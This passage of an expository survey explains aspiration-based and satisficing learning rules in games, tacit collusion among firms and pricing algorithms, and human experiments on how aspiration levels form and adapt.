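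Both theorems concern the limit as ε goes to zero and assume that any group smaller than the full set of players can change the payoff of someone outside the group. Players spend almost all their time at an outcome with the highest total payoff under Marden and colleagues' rule, and at the pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes) with the highest total payoff under Pradelski and Young's. If no pure equilibrium exists, Pradelski and Young's rule favours outcomes where the total payoff is high and players have little to gain from deviating.

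| Game | Pradelski and Young's rule | Marden and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example dilemma | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation |
| Chicken | One player defecting alone | Mutual cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |

### What a failed experiment does

The two rules differ mainly in how a content player responds when an experiment does not raise their payoff. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, such an experiment has no lasting effect. Suppose both players are defecting in the example dilemma and one tries cooperating. That player gets 0 instead of 1 and returns to defection. The other gets 4 for one round, waits, gets 1 again and stays content. Only a second experiment soon afterwards can unsettle the other player. If both are cooperating, a player who tries defecting once gets 4 instead of 3 and may adopt defection. Equilibria therefore last much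 longer than other outcomes when ε is small.

Under Marden and colleagues' rule, one experiment can unsettle any outcome, including an equilibrium. All outcomes are about equally easy to leave, so the share of time spent at each depends on how readily discontent players accept it. The next table gives the chance that two discontent players both accept an outcome when they reach it, with the example dilemma's payoffs divided by 5 to fit the required range.

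| Outcome | Total payoff before scaling | Chance if ε = 0.01 | Chance if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 6 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| One player defecting alone | 4 | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| Mutual defection | 2 | 0.06% | 0.0016% |

A smaller ε makes the players more selective but lengthens the search. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) notes that both rules keep ε fixed. The players therefore never settle permanently, and the share of time they spend elsewhere approaches zero only as ε does.

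Marden and colleagues had wind farms in mind. Each turbine affects the wind reaching the others in ways engineers understand poorly, so turbines that each maximize their own output can reduce the farm's total. The operator wants the highest total, even if a turbine could produce more by deviating.

When players have separate interests, the outcome with the highest total payoff can be a bad one. If T were 7 instead of 4 in the example dilemma, a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits would together receive 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Marden and colleagues' rule would then select the outcome with one defector. The total also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs, so multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant greater than 1 gives that player more weight.

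*Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) adds a fixed minimum payoff for each player. Players send one bit to signal whether they are content, and the algorithm searches for the highest combined payoff among outcomes that give everyone more than their minimum. In the modified dilemma, minimums of 1 would exclude exploitation and leave mutual cooperation as the only candidate.

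Random payoffs also cause problems. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, a content player with a benchmark payoff of 1 usually becomes discontent as soon as an arm like those in the example bandit pays 0. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), researchers had hardly studied noise in rules of this kind. In the one exception it names, all players hold their actions fixed during synchronized phases to measure their payoffs, which may be impractical if they cannot coordinate.

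### Satisficing paths

The word "satisfied" has a different meaning in work on satisficing paths. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) calls a player satisfied if its strategy is a best reply to the others' current strategies. A satisficing path is a sequence in which satisfied players keep their strategies, while unsatisfied players may switch to any strategy, including a worse one. A player's threshold is the highest expected payoff it can get against the others' current strategies. In the example dilemma, both players are unsatisfied when they cooperate and get 3 each, but satisfied when they defect and get 1 each.

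Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in every game with finitely many players and actions, a satisficing path leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium. The path never needs more moves than there are players. Matching pennies illustrates how this works. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, the second if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time. Players who always switch to a best reply chase each other in circles, but the following path reaches the equilibrium in two moves:

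1. Both start by always choosing heads. The first player is satisfied and the second is not.
2. The second player changes to heads 40% of the time and tails 60%. Always choosing tails would be better, so it is still unsatisfied. The first player would now do better with tails, so it is unsatisfied too.
3. Both are free to move, and both change to choosing each side half the time.

The general proof also begins by making more players unsatisfied. If everyone becomes unsatisfied, they can all move to an equilibrium together. Otherwise, the process reaches a point where no permitted change can make another player unsatisfied without satisfying someone else. The unsatisfied players then move to an equilibrium among themselves while the satisfied players keep their strategies. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that the satisfied players remain satisfied, so the result is an equilibrium of the whole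 game.

The theorem shows that a path exists but gives players no practical way to find it. In the proof, an analyst who knows the whole game picks every move, and computing an equilibrium can be very hard. Still, the theorem implies that unsatisfied learners can search at random while satisfied players keep their best replies. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) had already used this idea in an algorithm for symmetric games whose state changes over time, and proved that the algorithm leads to approximate equilibrium.

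If players must choose single actions and cannot randomize, a satisficing path to equilibrium may not exist. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with one equilibrium in single actions that no such path can reach if exactly two players are satisfied at the start. It is unknown whether the general theorem holds if players are satisfied with a strategy that is only nearly a best reply.

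*Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) defines satisfaction more loosely, by letting each player choose any of their best few replies. Games often have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, but almost all games with many players have an outcome where everyone plays one of their two best replies. In a game with only two actions per player, every outcome meets this standard, so it rules out none of the outcomes in the example dilemma.

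### Aspirations set by a user

All these multi-player rules use aspirations to help machines find some kind of optimum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, use them to avoid maximization. They worry that a machine told to maximize a measure may score highly in extreme or unintended ways. In their design, the user specifies a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, and the agent plans so that the expected result falls within this set.

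Suppose an agent has two actions, which yield 3 and 9, and the user wants an expected result between 4 and 6. The agent first selects an action freely, then mixes in another to keep the average within the range. If it selects the action that yields 3, it can take that action with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6, for an average of 4. Only the average is guaranteed to fall within the range, and each individual result is still either 3 or 9, both outside it. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could also prefer actions that make the result less variable.

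In a longer task, the agent derives a new aspiration for each step from the previous one. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a rich state, where the agent can still get anything from 0 to 20, or a poor one, where it can get from 0 to 10. Its expected result can then be anything from 0 to 15. An aspiration of 6 is 40% of the way up this range, so the agent aims for 8 in the rich state and 4 in the poor one, which still averages 6. A habituating learner would raise its aspiration after a run of good payoffs, but good luck does not lead this agent to seek more on average than the user asked for.

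If the user asks for "at least 6", the agent starts as an ordinary satisficer and accepts any result from 6 up to the maximum. But the range of acceptable results may shrink from step to step to stay achievable, and its upper end can fall below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing, even when an ordinary satisficer might not.

Because many actions are compatible with the aspiration, the agent can also consider safety when choosing among them. It can favour actions that resemble what people usually do, or avoid states where a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise that the agent should not optimize these criteria either. They recommend choosing partly at random among adequate actions, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

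A user-set aspiration also supplies something missing from the economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, which describes how people adjust targets for several goals at once but not where the first targets come from. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) argues that designers of AI agents can set these first targets in the software around the model. It also cites a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus, whose programmed agents often changed their thresholds during a search, much as Selten's theory predicts for goals that prove unrealistic. Dima and colleagues' agent checks at the start that the aspiration is achievable, so it does not need to give up a goal midway. This check requires an accurate model of the environment, which the S-algorithm and the mood-based rules do not need.

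## Competing firms and tacit collusion

In tacit collusion, firms earn profits above the competitive level without any agreement. Firms can do this even if they only check whether their profits are acceptable. In Dixon's model, the acceptable level is the average profit in the economy, and every firm ends up earning as much as it would in a cartel. In Sidney Winter's theory, firms are content to break even, and profits fall to zero. The results differ largely because Winter's firms can expand and face new rivals, whereas each of Dixon's markets always has two firms.

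### Acceptable profits in a duopoly

One of Dixon's examples is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output, which is Dixon's market with the numbers scaled up.

| Outcome | Outputs | Price | Profits | Some firm is dissatisfied if the average profit exceeds |
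|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 16 |
| One firm breaks away from collusion | 3 and 4 | 5 | 15 and 20 | 15 |
| Collusion | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 |

The firms' combined profit is highest, at 36, when total output is 6. Producing 3 each is not a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that raises its output to 4 earns 20 instead of 18. The Nash equilibrium already gives both firms more than the competitive profit of zero, and the open question is whether they can earn more than the equilibrium profit.

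The last column shows when each outcome stops being acceptable, where A is the average profit in the economy. Competition stops being acceptable as soon as firms elsewhere make any profit, and the Nash equilibrium does so once the average rises above 16. Collusion is always acceptable because no pair can earn more than 18 per firm, so the average cannot exceed 18.

### How collusion spreads

Dixon's economy consists of a very large number of identical duopolies. A firm that earns at least the average profit, A, repeats its strategy. A firm that earns less picks a new one, with at least some minimum probability on every available strategy. Firms need not know the demand curve or even that they have a rival. Dixon justifies the average-profit standard by pressure from capital markets, where a firm with poor profits may go bankrupt, be taken over or have its managers replaced. The mathematics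 is the same whether the old firm changes its strategy or a new firm takes its place.

The proof has four steps, given here for the duopoly above:

1. Two colluding firms earn 18 each, which is never below average, so they never change. The share of colluding markets can therefore only rise.
2. If two firms earn equal but unacceptable profits, both experiment. They have at least a fixed chance of both choosing an output of 3. If such markets remained common, the colluding share would eventually pass 100%, so they must die out.
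3. If profits are unequal and one firm is dissatisfied, that firm may happen to choose the same output as its rival, which makes their profits equal. Markets of this kind would keep producing the ones in step 2, so they must die out too.
4. Almost every firm then earns at least the average, which is possible only if almost all earn the same. Since some firms are colluding and earning 18, the others must be earning 18 as well.

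The theorem requires some markets to collude at some point. If every market started at the Nash equilibrium, the average would be 16, everyone would be satisfied, and nothing would change. But if even 1% of markets colluded and the rest were at the Nash equilibrium, the average would be 16.02, and all the firms earning 16 would start to experiment. Whereas two isolated players with slowly moving aspirations abandon mutual defection because they are used to higher payoffs, Dixon's firms abandon the Nash equilibrium because firms in other markets earn more.

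Dixon simulated this duopoly with 21 possible outputs, starting with markets spread evenly over all pairs of outputs. At first more markets moved to the Nash equilibrium than to collusion, since average profit was still below 16. After about 50 rounds, collusion became more common. Average profit approached 18 but dropped suddenly at times. These drops occurred because whenever the average passed the profit at some common outcome, both firms in every market at that outcome began experimenting at once, and most of their experiments earned low profits. Progress was slow because two firms choosing at random have only a 1 in 441 chance of both picking the collusive output.

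Dixon also describes cases in which collusion does not take over. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, if dissatisfied firms always switch to a best reply, they all defect, and no new market ever starts to collude. Even a tiny chance of choosing cooperation instead restores the theorem. The problem is more serious if one-sided exploitation yields a higher joint payoff than collusion. With T = 6, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the average payoff in the economy can settle at 2.125. Colluding firms earn only 2, so they too are dissatisfied, and only one market in eight colludes at any time.

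Collusion is also unstable when one firm in each market has higher costs, because that firm earns less than average under collusion and keeps experimenting. Dixon can restore a tendency to collude by giving higher-cost firms a lower aspiration, but other outcomes may then persist as well.

### Firms that only need to break even

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, combined satisficing with competition for survival. A firm keeps its methods unless it makes a loss, so its aspiration level is A = 0. Firms that lose money shrink and look for better methods, profitable firms expand, and some firms go on innovating. The industry reaches competitive equilibrium, where no firm earns more than it needs to stay in business.

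The same demand curve illustrates the process if 12 minus total output is now the margin between price and unit cost. Two firms producing 3 each have a margin of 6 and earn 18 each. A third firm of the same size reduces the margin to 3 and each firm's profit to 9, and a fourth reduces both to zero. Every firm is satisfied throughout, but profits fall because the industry grows, and growth stops only when there is no profit left to attract it. A firm can then restart the process by finding a cheaper method. It makes a profit at the current price and expands, which pushes the other firms into losses until they find equally cheap methods or shrink.

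The aspiration level A alone therefore does not explain why Dixon and Winter reach opposite results. If Dixon's firms had an aspiration of zero, each duopoly would keep any outcome that avoided losses, including collusion. If Winter's firms aspired to the average profit, the expansion of profitable firms could still drive profits down everywhere, and once the average reached zero the two aspirations would be the same. Dixon's result requires both an aspiration that rises with other firms' success and markets that keep new firms out. Dixon left the case with entry to later work.

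Winter's competitive result does not cover every form of innovation. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, found that industries with rapid technological change tend to become more concentrated than those with slower change. Blume and Easley examined a related model in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximizing firms survive, but the market may still not reach a competitive equilibrium.

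### Trial and error

Firms in a single market can also reach collusion without knowing what the others earn. Huck, Normann and Oechssler studied firms that change output by one small step each round in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (2000). A firm keeps moving in the same direction if its profit rose and reverses if its profit fell. The aspiration is in effect the previous round's profit, as in the rule called YESTERDAY, but a firm that falls short of it changes direction instead of switching to a different action.

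When both firms cut output by a small step, each sells less but at a higher price. In the duopoly above, this raises a firm's profit if its output is more than half the price. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and the price is 4, so both gain from the cut and keep cutting. They stop gaining at the collusive outcome, where each produces 3 and the price is 6. If they cut further, their profits fall and both reverse direction.

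This argument assumes that the firms move together, and the rule tends to produce this by narrowing the gap between their outputs. Suppose one firm produces more than the other and both are cutting output. The smaller firm gains less from the rising price, so its profit falls first and it reverses while the larger firm is still cutting, which shrinks the gap by two steps. When both are raising output, the larger firm reverses first, and the gap shrinks again. Huck and colleagues prove that a duopoly with identical costs converges to the joint-profit maximum, apart from small movements around it, if firms occasionally change direction at random.

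In simulations with two to ten firms, random changes always led to collusion in the end. Without them, the firms could get stuck in a cycle far from collusion. This never happened with two firms, but did in 2.7% of runs with three and 20% with ten. A firm with steps twice as large as the others' ended up with twice their output. Trial and error also produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players adjust their probability of cooperating in small steps and receive the expected payoff.

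In a 1999 experiment by the same economists, subjects followed the rule only partly. It correctly predicted the direction of 80% of their changes in output, but most subjects changed output by more than one step, and total output stayed far from the collusive level. The theory requires every firm to follow the rule, so occasional violations by a few firms can prevent collusion.

### From imitation to collusion in the laboratory

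Subjects who can see their rivals' profits often copy the most successful firm, which makes the market more competitive. In the duopoly above, a firm producing 4 earns 20 while its rival earns 15 from an output of 3. If the rival also switches to 4, both earn 16. If one then tries 5, it earns 15 and the other earns 12, so the larger output still looks better even though both firms are worse off. Copying continues until the price reaches zero. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that imitation with rare mistakes leads to this outcome. Dixon's firms avoid it because they compare their profits with those in the whole economy, so when a market becomes more competitive, its firms' profits fall below that standard.

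Earlier experiments, which lasted about 50 periods, had mostly confirmed Vega-Redondo's prediction. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Friedman, Huck and colleagues had 72 subjects play in markets of two or three firms for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The subjects did not know how profits depended on output, but after every period they saw each firm's output and profit. They got new rivals after 400 and 800 periods. The table gives medians per firm, with the theoretical outcomes below.

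| | Output, two firms | Profit, two firms | Output, three firms | Profit, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| Competition | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Collusion | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

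Results in the first 50 periods resembled those of the earlier experiments. Output then fell below the Nash level. By the last 400 periods, duopolists earned almost the full collusive profit, while groups of three had moved only part of the way toward it.

Friedman and colleagues estimated which rules the subjects were using. In the first 50 periods, subjects moved toward the highest output in their market. By the last 50, they mostly moved toward their rivals' average output. Throughout, they showed some tendency to keep changing output in the same direction after profit rose and to reverse direction after it fell. Matching a rival's output supports collusion because it makes raising output unprofitable after the first round. In the linear duopoly, a firm that raises its output from 3 to 4 earns 20 once, but only 16 after its rival matches it. If the firm returns to 3, its rival matches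 that too, and cooperation resumes.

Subjects reached this point without ever learning their best replies, and few realized that the Nash output was the best reply to itself. Friedman and colleagues think dissatisfaction with low profits probably led subjects to give up imitation, but this remains a guess because the experiment did not measure what profits they found acceptable. Most subjects knew they could gain by breaking away from collusion, and collusion tended to collapse in the last few periods, when rivals had little time to respond. This behaviour does not look like satisficing, because a duopolist content with a profit of 69 would have had no reason to change.

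Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a linear demand curve, markets of two or four firms, and the same rivals for all 1,200 periods. Three of their six duopolies sustained collusion, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the six four-firm markets colluded permanently, and their median output stayed above the Nash level. People thus seem to collude tacitly only when there are very few firms, whereas the simulated trial-and-error learners colluded in markets of ten.

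### Why pricing algorithms charge high prices

Many companies now use learning programs to set their prices. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. Most research on how such algorithms could raise margins simulates Q-learning. A Q-learner is designed to maximize and has no aspiration level. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimated long-run value and sometimes tries another at random.

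In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learners in a simulated market often learned to charge collusive prices. If one of them undercut the other, prices fell and then gradually recovered. The obvious explanation is that the programs learned to punish undercutting. Each program bases its price on the prices charged in the previous round, so it can learn to charge a high price after high prices and a low one after undercutting. A program that undercuts then loses more profit in later rounds than it gains at first.

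Possnig studies a related type of algorithm in a repeated Cournot game and shows that what the algorithms learn depends on what they keep track of. If they observe only the last price, they can learn to repeat the one-round Nash equilibrium, provided that best replies are not too sensitive to the other firms' output. With a suitably richer record of past play, they may never settle on that equilibrium and can instead learn a collusive scheme that alternates between low output and, as punishment, high output.

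But Q-learners can also cooperate when they remember no past actions and so cannot punish. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace this to a statistical link between the learners' estimates, which they call spontaneous coupling. In the example dilemma, for learners that care only about the current payoff, it works roughly as follows:

1. Both learners cooperate, and each estimates that cooperation is worth 3. Their occasional experiments with defection pay 4, so their estimates for defection rise.
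2. When one learner's estimate for defection passes 3, it begins to defect. The other now gets 0 for cooperating and soon defects too.
3. Both get 1, and their estimates for defection fall. If each payoff closes a tenth of the gap between estimate and payoff, an estimate of 4 drops below 3 after four rounds.
4. Meanwhile they rarely try cooperation, so their estimates for it stay high. Once defection looks worse, both return to cooperation at about the same time.

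The learners therefore go through cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. These cycles require the estimate for a neglected action to change slowly. If a learner updates all its estimates at the same speed, for instance because it also sees the payoff the other action would have given, its estimates reflect the constant advantage of defection, so the coupling disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the same mechanism can sustain high prices, or lead advertisers to divide keywords among themselves in online auctions. An auction platform could prevent this by giving bidding programs enough feedback about bids they did not make.

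### Comparison with disappointed satisficers

Banchio and Mantegazza note that their mechanism resembles the aspiration-based models of Karandikar and colleagues and of Bendor and colleagues. In both cases, mutual defection ends because it yields less than the players have learned to expect. The outdated estimate for cooperation works like an aspiration level of about 3, and a learner stops defecting when its estimate for defection falls below that level. Both kinds of learner also find the best reply to an opponent that never changes its action.

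Aspiration-based players and Q-learners stop resembling each other when cooperation is going well. An aspiration-based player whose A has settled at 3 is satisfied with mutual cooperation and changes its action only after a tremble, whereas a Q-learner getting 3 abandons cooperation as soon as its estimate for defection is higher. Information about forgone payoffs stops spontaneous coupling between Q-learners, but an aspiration-based player that looks only at the payoffs it receives would ignore it. Researchers can therefore use this information to tell the two mechanisms apart. The path of prices after a deviation is less informative, since learned punishment, coupling and disappointment can all produce a fall followed by a recovery.

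Even learned punishment can take the form of an aspiration rule. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Q-learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and R set at 32, 40 or 48. In the main version, the learners remembered one round. When they cooperated, they mostly used either Pavlov or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection.

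For a win-stay, lose-shift player with a fixed aspiration A, the value of A would determine which of the two patterns it follows. With R = 40, for example, A = 30 gives Pavlov and A = 45 gives win-shift-lose-shift. The Q-learners arrived at these patterns without an aspiration, by comparing the estimated values of their actions after each possible outcome. Kasberger and colleagues explain win-shift-lose-shift by a mechanism that resembles coupling. Two learners that are both defecting may start trying cooperation at about the same time, and the high payoff then reinforces the change for both.

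More exploration during training made Pavlov more common, but only when the reward for mutual cooperation (R) was high. When R was 32 and learners valued future payoffs highly, 92% of those with the most exploration always defected. At this reward, 2R is less than T + P, so Pavlov does not resist defectors. When R is 40 or 48, 2R is greater than T + P.

Other learned strategies do not fit the analogy. Some learners adopted tit-for-tat, which no fixed aspiration produces. Matching also affected which strategies they learned. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched learners within larger groups, win-stay-lose-shift disappeared and GRIM became the main cooperative strategy. The analogy also fails once a trained Q-learner stops updating, because its strategy then stays fixed however low its payoffs are.

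Q-learners do not always cooperate either. With the standard settings, their cooperation rate never exceeded 60%, and people cooperated more in all twelve combinations of reward and weight on the future. The difference was significant in eight of them. In one combination with R = 40, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35% of the time. The algorithms cooperated slightly more than people only when they explored a lot during training and both the reward and the weight on the future were high.

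## What experiments with people show about aspirations

In many repeated tasks, people choose as if they were comparing payoffs with a standard, A. Experimenters rarely observe A directly. They usually infer it from the choices, but quite different rules can produce the same choices.

### Pavlov-like players

In *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wedekind and Milinski (1996) tested whether people play more like Pavlov or more like generous tit-for-tat. According to the website Frozen Evolution, the players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern, who played for money and did not know the theory. Cooperation dominated whether the players moved simultaneously or took turns. In both versions, 70% of the players used a Pavlov-like strategy and 30% used one like generous tit-for-tat. As theory predicts, the Pavlov-like players did better with simultaneous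 moves and the others did better with alternating moves.

The Pavlov-like players also lost less to defectors than Pavlov would, and exploited cooperators more readily. Masuda and Nakamura's learner improves on Pavlov in the same two ways because its aspiration changes. But a longer memory could have the same effect, and Frozen Evolution reports that the students used information from several earlier rounds. The students' choices therefore do not show that they had an aspiration between P and R.

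### Moody conditional cooperation

In groups, many people are conditional cooperators, meaning they cooperate more when more of the others have just cooperated. Several experiments found a "moody" form of this behaviour, in which people respond this way only if they themselves cooperated in the previous round. After defecting, they are no more likely to cooperate when others have cooperated, and sometimes slightly less likely.

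In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) reproduced both patterns with simulated Bush–Mosteller learners that had a fixed aspiration level A and no information about anyone else's actions. The 100 learners occupied a square grid. For 25 rounds, each chose one action per round to play against all four neighbours. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each learner compared A with its average payoff from the four games, and took the opposite of its intended action 20% of the time.

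Both patterns appeared reliably when A was between S and P, which are 0 and 1 here. If a share f of the neighbours cooperate, a cooperator averages 3f and a defector averages 1 + 4f. With A = 0.5, a cooperator is disappointed when no neighbour cooperates and increasingly satisfied as more of them do, so its next move depends on theirs. A defector is always satisfied, and cooperative neighbours strengthen its habit of defecting.

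With A = 2, in Pavlov's range, the patterns disappeared. When all their neighbours had defected, learners were more likely to cooperate if they had just defected than if they had just cooperated, which is the opposite of what people do. With A = −1, every payoff was satisfactory and the neighbours' actions had little effect.

GRIM, the win-stay, lose-shift counterpart of such a learner, did not reproduce the moody pattern even with random mistakes, so the gradual change in probabilities was necessary to produce it. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may behave like noisy GRIM players because this strategy, unlike Pavlov, protects them from players who always defect.

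### A test with 200 students

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation with 200 undergraduates at Hokkaido University, who played in groups of four. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 25 yen per round and could give up 15 yen so that each of the other three got 10. In a public goods game, players decided how much of the 25 yen to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Everyone played 20 rounds of each game. Half the students kept the same partners throughout a game, and the other half got new ones every round.

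Cooperation declined over time in both games. In the dilemma with fixed partners, students cooperated more when more of the others had cooperated, even if they had just defected themselves. In earlier experiments, people who had just defected did not respond to others' cooperation in this way. The students' own last move still affected how much they cooperated overall. With changing partners, students in the dilemma did not respond to others' cooperation.

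Horita and colleagues then fitted four models to the choices. The two conditional models predict a player's next move from the others' last moves, and the moody one also uses the player's own last move. The Bush–Mosteller model has a fixed A. The Roth–Erev model has no aspiration; it scores each action by the payoffs that action has brought and makes the higher-scoring action more likely. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures poor fit and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. Only values in the same row are comparable.

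| Game and partners | Conditional | Moody conditional | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

A learning model fitted best in three of the four cases, but the best-fitting aspiration level, A, was always below the lowest possible payoff. In the dilemma, that payoff was the 10 yen a lone cooperator received. The fitted model therefore implies that no payoff disappointed anyone. This undermines the explanation from the simulations, which depends on lone cooperators being disappointed.

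With such a low A, a Bush–Mosteller learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it does, and the likelihood rises faster when the payoff is high. Such a model suits people with stable habits. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), one of the experiments that found moody cooperation, reports that 25–45% of its players almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The learning models may have fitted well partly because they can build up such habits over many rounds, whereas the conditional models use only the previous round.

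### Thresholds in bandit tasks

Bandit experiments give clearer evidence of a threshold. In the first of five experiments, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, had 258 people choose 300 times between two decks of cards. Each ace earned two cents, and the proportion of aces in each deck changed unpredictably. Zid and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

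- A value learner estimates the payoff of each deck and tends to choose the deck with the higher estimate.
- A threshold learner estimates only the payoff of the deck it is using, and tends to leave when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold.
- A win-stay, lose-shift learner responds only to the last card.

The threshold model had the lowest AIC, at 47,675, compared with 49,840 for the value learner and 84,740 for win-stay, lose-shift. People stayed with a deck after 93% of wins but left it after only 39% of losses, so they seem to have compared the aspiration level A with an estimate of the deck's mean payoff rather than with the latest payoff.

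Other evidence favoured a threshold. People switched most when both decks were poor, whereas a value learner switches most when the decks are hard to tell apart. The value of the deck they were not using had little effect on their choices. Simulated value learners earned more than threshold learners, so the task did not reward people for ignoring that value.

Zid and colleagues also tested more complex value learners. One with a flexible memory of past choices fitted better than the simple threshold model. With the same memory added, the threshold model again fitted better, but the difference for the typical participant was tiny (median AICs of 168.6 and 168.9).

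The other four experiments had 95, 270, 150 and 29 participants, and the threshold model fitted the pooled choices better in each. Its advantage grew with the number of options. In the smallest experiment, people did the task once with a touchscreen and once with eye movements. Their estimated thresholds correlated at 0.79 between the two versions, while their learning rates correlated at 0.45. All five experiments used random payoffs with changing probabilities, and Zid and colleagues caution that people may compare values more often in other tasks, such as bandits with fixed probabilities.

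In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017), a win-stay, lose-shift model that learns how often to stay and shift fitted the data better than the simplest version. The paper also points out that a value learner follows win-stay, lose-shift if only the latest outcome affects its estimates and it never explores. A good fit for win-stay, lose-shift may therefore mean only that someone has a short memory.

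### Giving people an aspiration

Experimenters can assign the aspiration level A instead of inferring it. The manuscript *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* describes four studies in which people chose among three investments for 50 rounds. In the first study, the investments paid 25, 20 and 15 virtual dollars on average, with each payoff up to 10 above or below the average. Some participants were told that the previous manager had earned $25 per round, and others were told $20. All were told to aim higher.

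People with the higher goal chose the best investment more often, the opposite of what win-stay, lose-shift predicts. With A = 25, the three investments fall short of the goal 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, so a win-stay, lose-shift player would choose the best one in 46% of rounds. With A = 20, they fall short less often, and the player would choose the best one in 55% of rounds.

The manuscript explains the result by supposing that people count each payoff as a success or a failure and learn how often each investment succeeds. The worst investment never pays more than 25, so someone with the higher goal sees it fail every time and soon avoids it, while someone with the lower goal sees it succeed a quarter of the time. The higher goal became a disadvantage when the ranking of the investments changed midway, because people who had settled on a favourite were slower to leave it.

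### How fast aspirations move

Organizations often write down their performance targets, which gives researchers a more direct record of changing aspirations. In *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, Lant (1992) studied the goals of groups acting as top management teams of simulated firms. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (2002) reports that such controlled studies support a model in which the new target depends on the old one and on the gap between performance and the old target. Habituation is the special case in which the new target equals the old one plus λ times the gap.

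The financial services study found the same two effects in field data. It also found that the further a unit was ahead of comparable units, the lower its next target was, other things being equal. The study attributes this to managers' efforts to even out performance. Targets can therefore serve purposes besides recording what someone finds satisfactory.

Garrett and Daw (2020), in *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, estimated separately how fast people's standards rise and how fast they fall. Participants saw one offer at a time, each worth points but requiring a wait. The best policy is to accept an offer only if it yields at least as many points per second as the participant earns on average. Someone who averages 5 points per second should reject 40 points for a ten-second wait, because that yields only 4 points per second. Each participant completed one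 block with mostly good offers and one with mostly bad offers.

People who started in the poor block became much choosier when offers improved. People who started in the rich block hardly lowered their standards when offers got worse, so they rejected offers they should have accepted. Garrett and Daw explained this with a model in which a person's standard is their estimated earning rate. Every second, the standard moves part of the way toward what the person earned in that second, and the table shows what share of the gap it closes.

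| Experiment | Participants | When rising | When falling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.50% | 0.16% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.47% | 0.18% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 38 | 2.79% | 1.52% | 1.8 |

Without reward, the standard would take about seven minutes to halve at the rate it fell in the first experiment, and about 45 seconds at the rate in the third. The third experiment inserted a block of only the worst offers between the rich and poor blocks, and the order of those two blocks no longer made a significant difference.

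*Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* (2020) found a similar order effect. In poor conditions, participants who had started there accepted 83% of middling offers, while those who had come from good conditions accepted only 40%.

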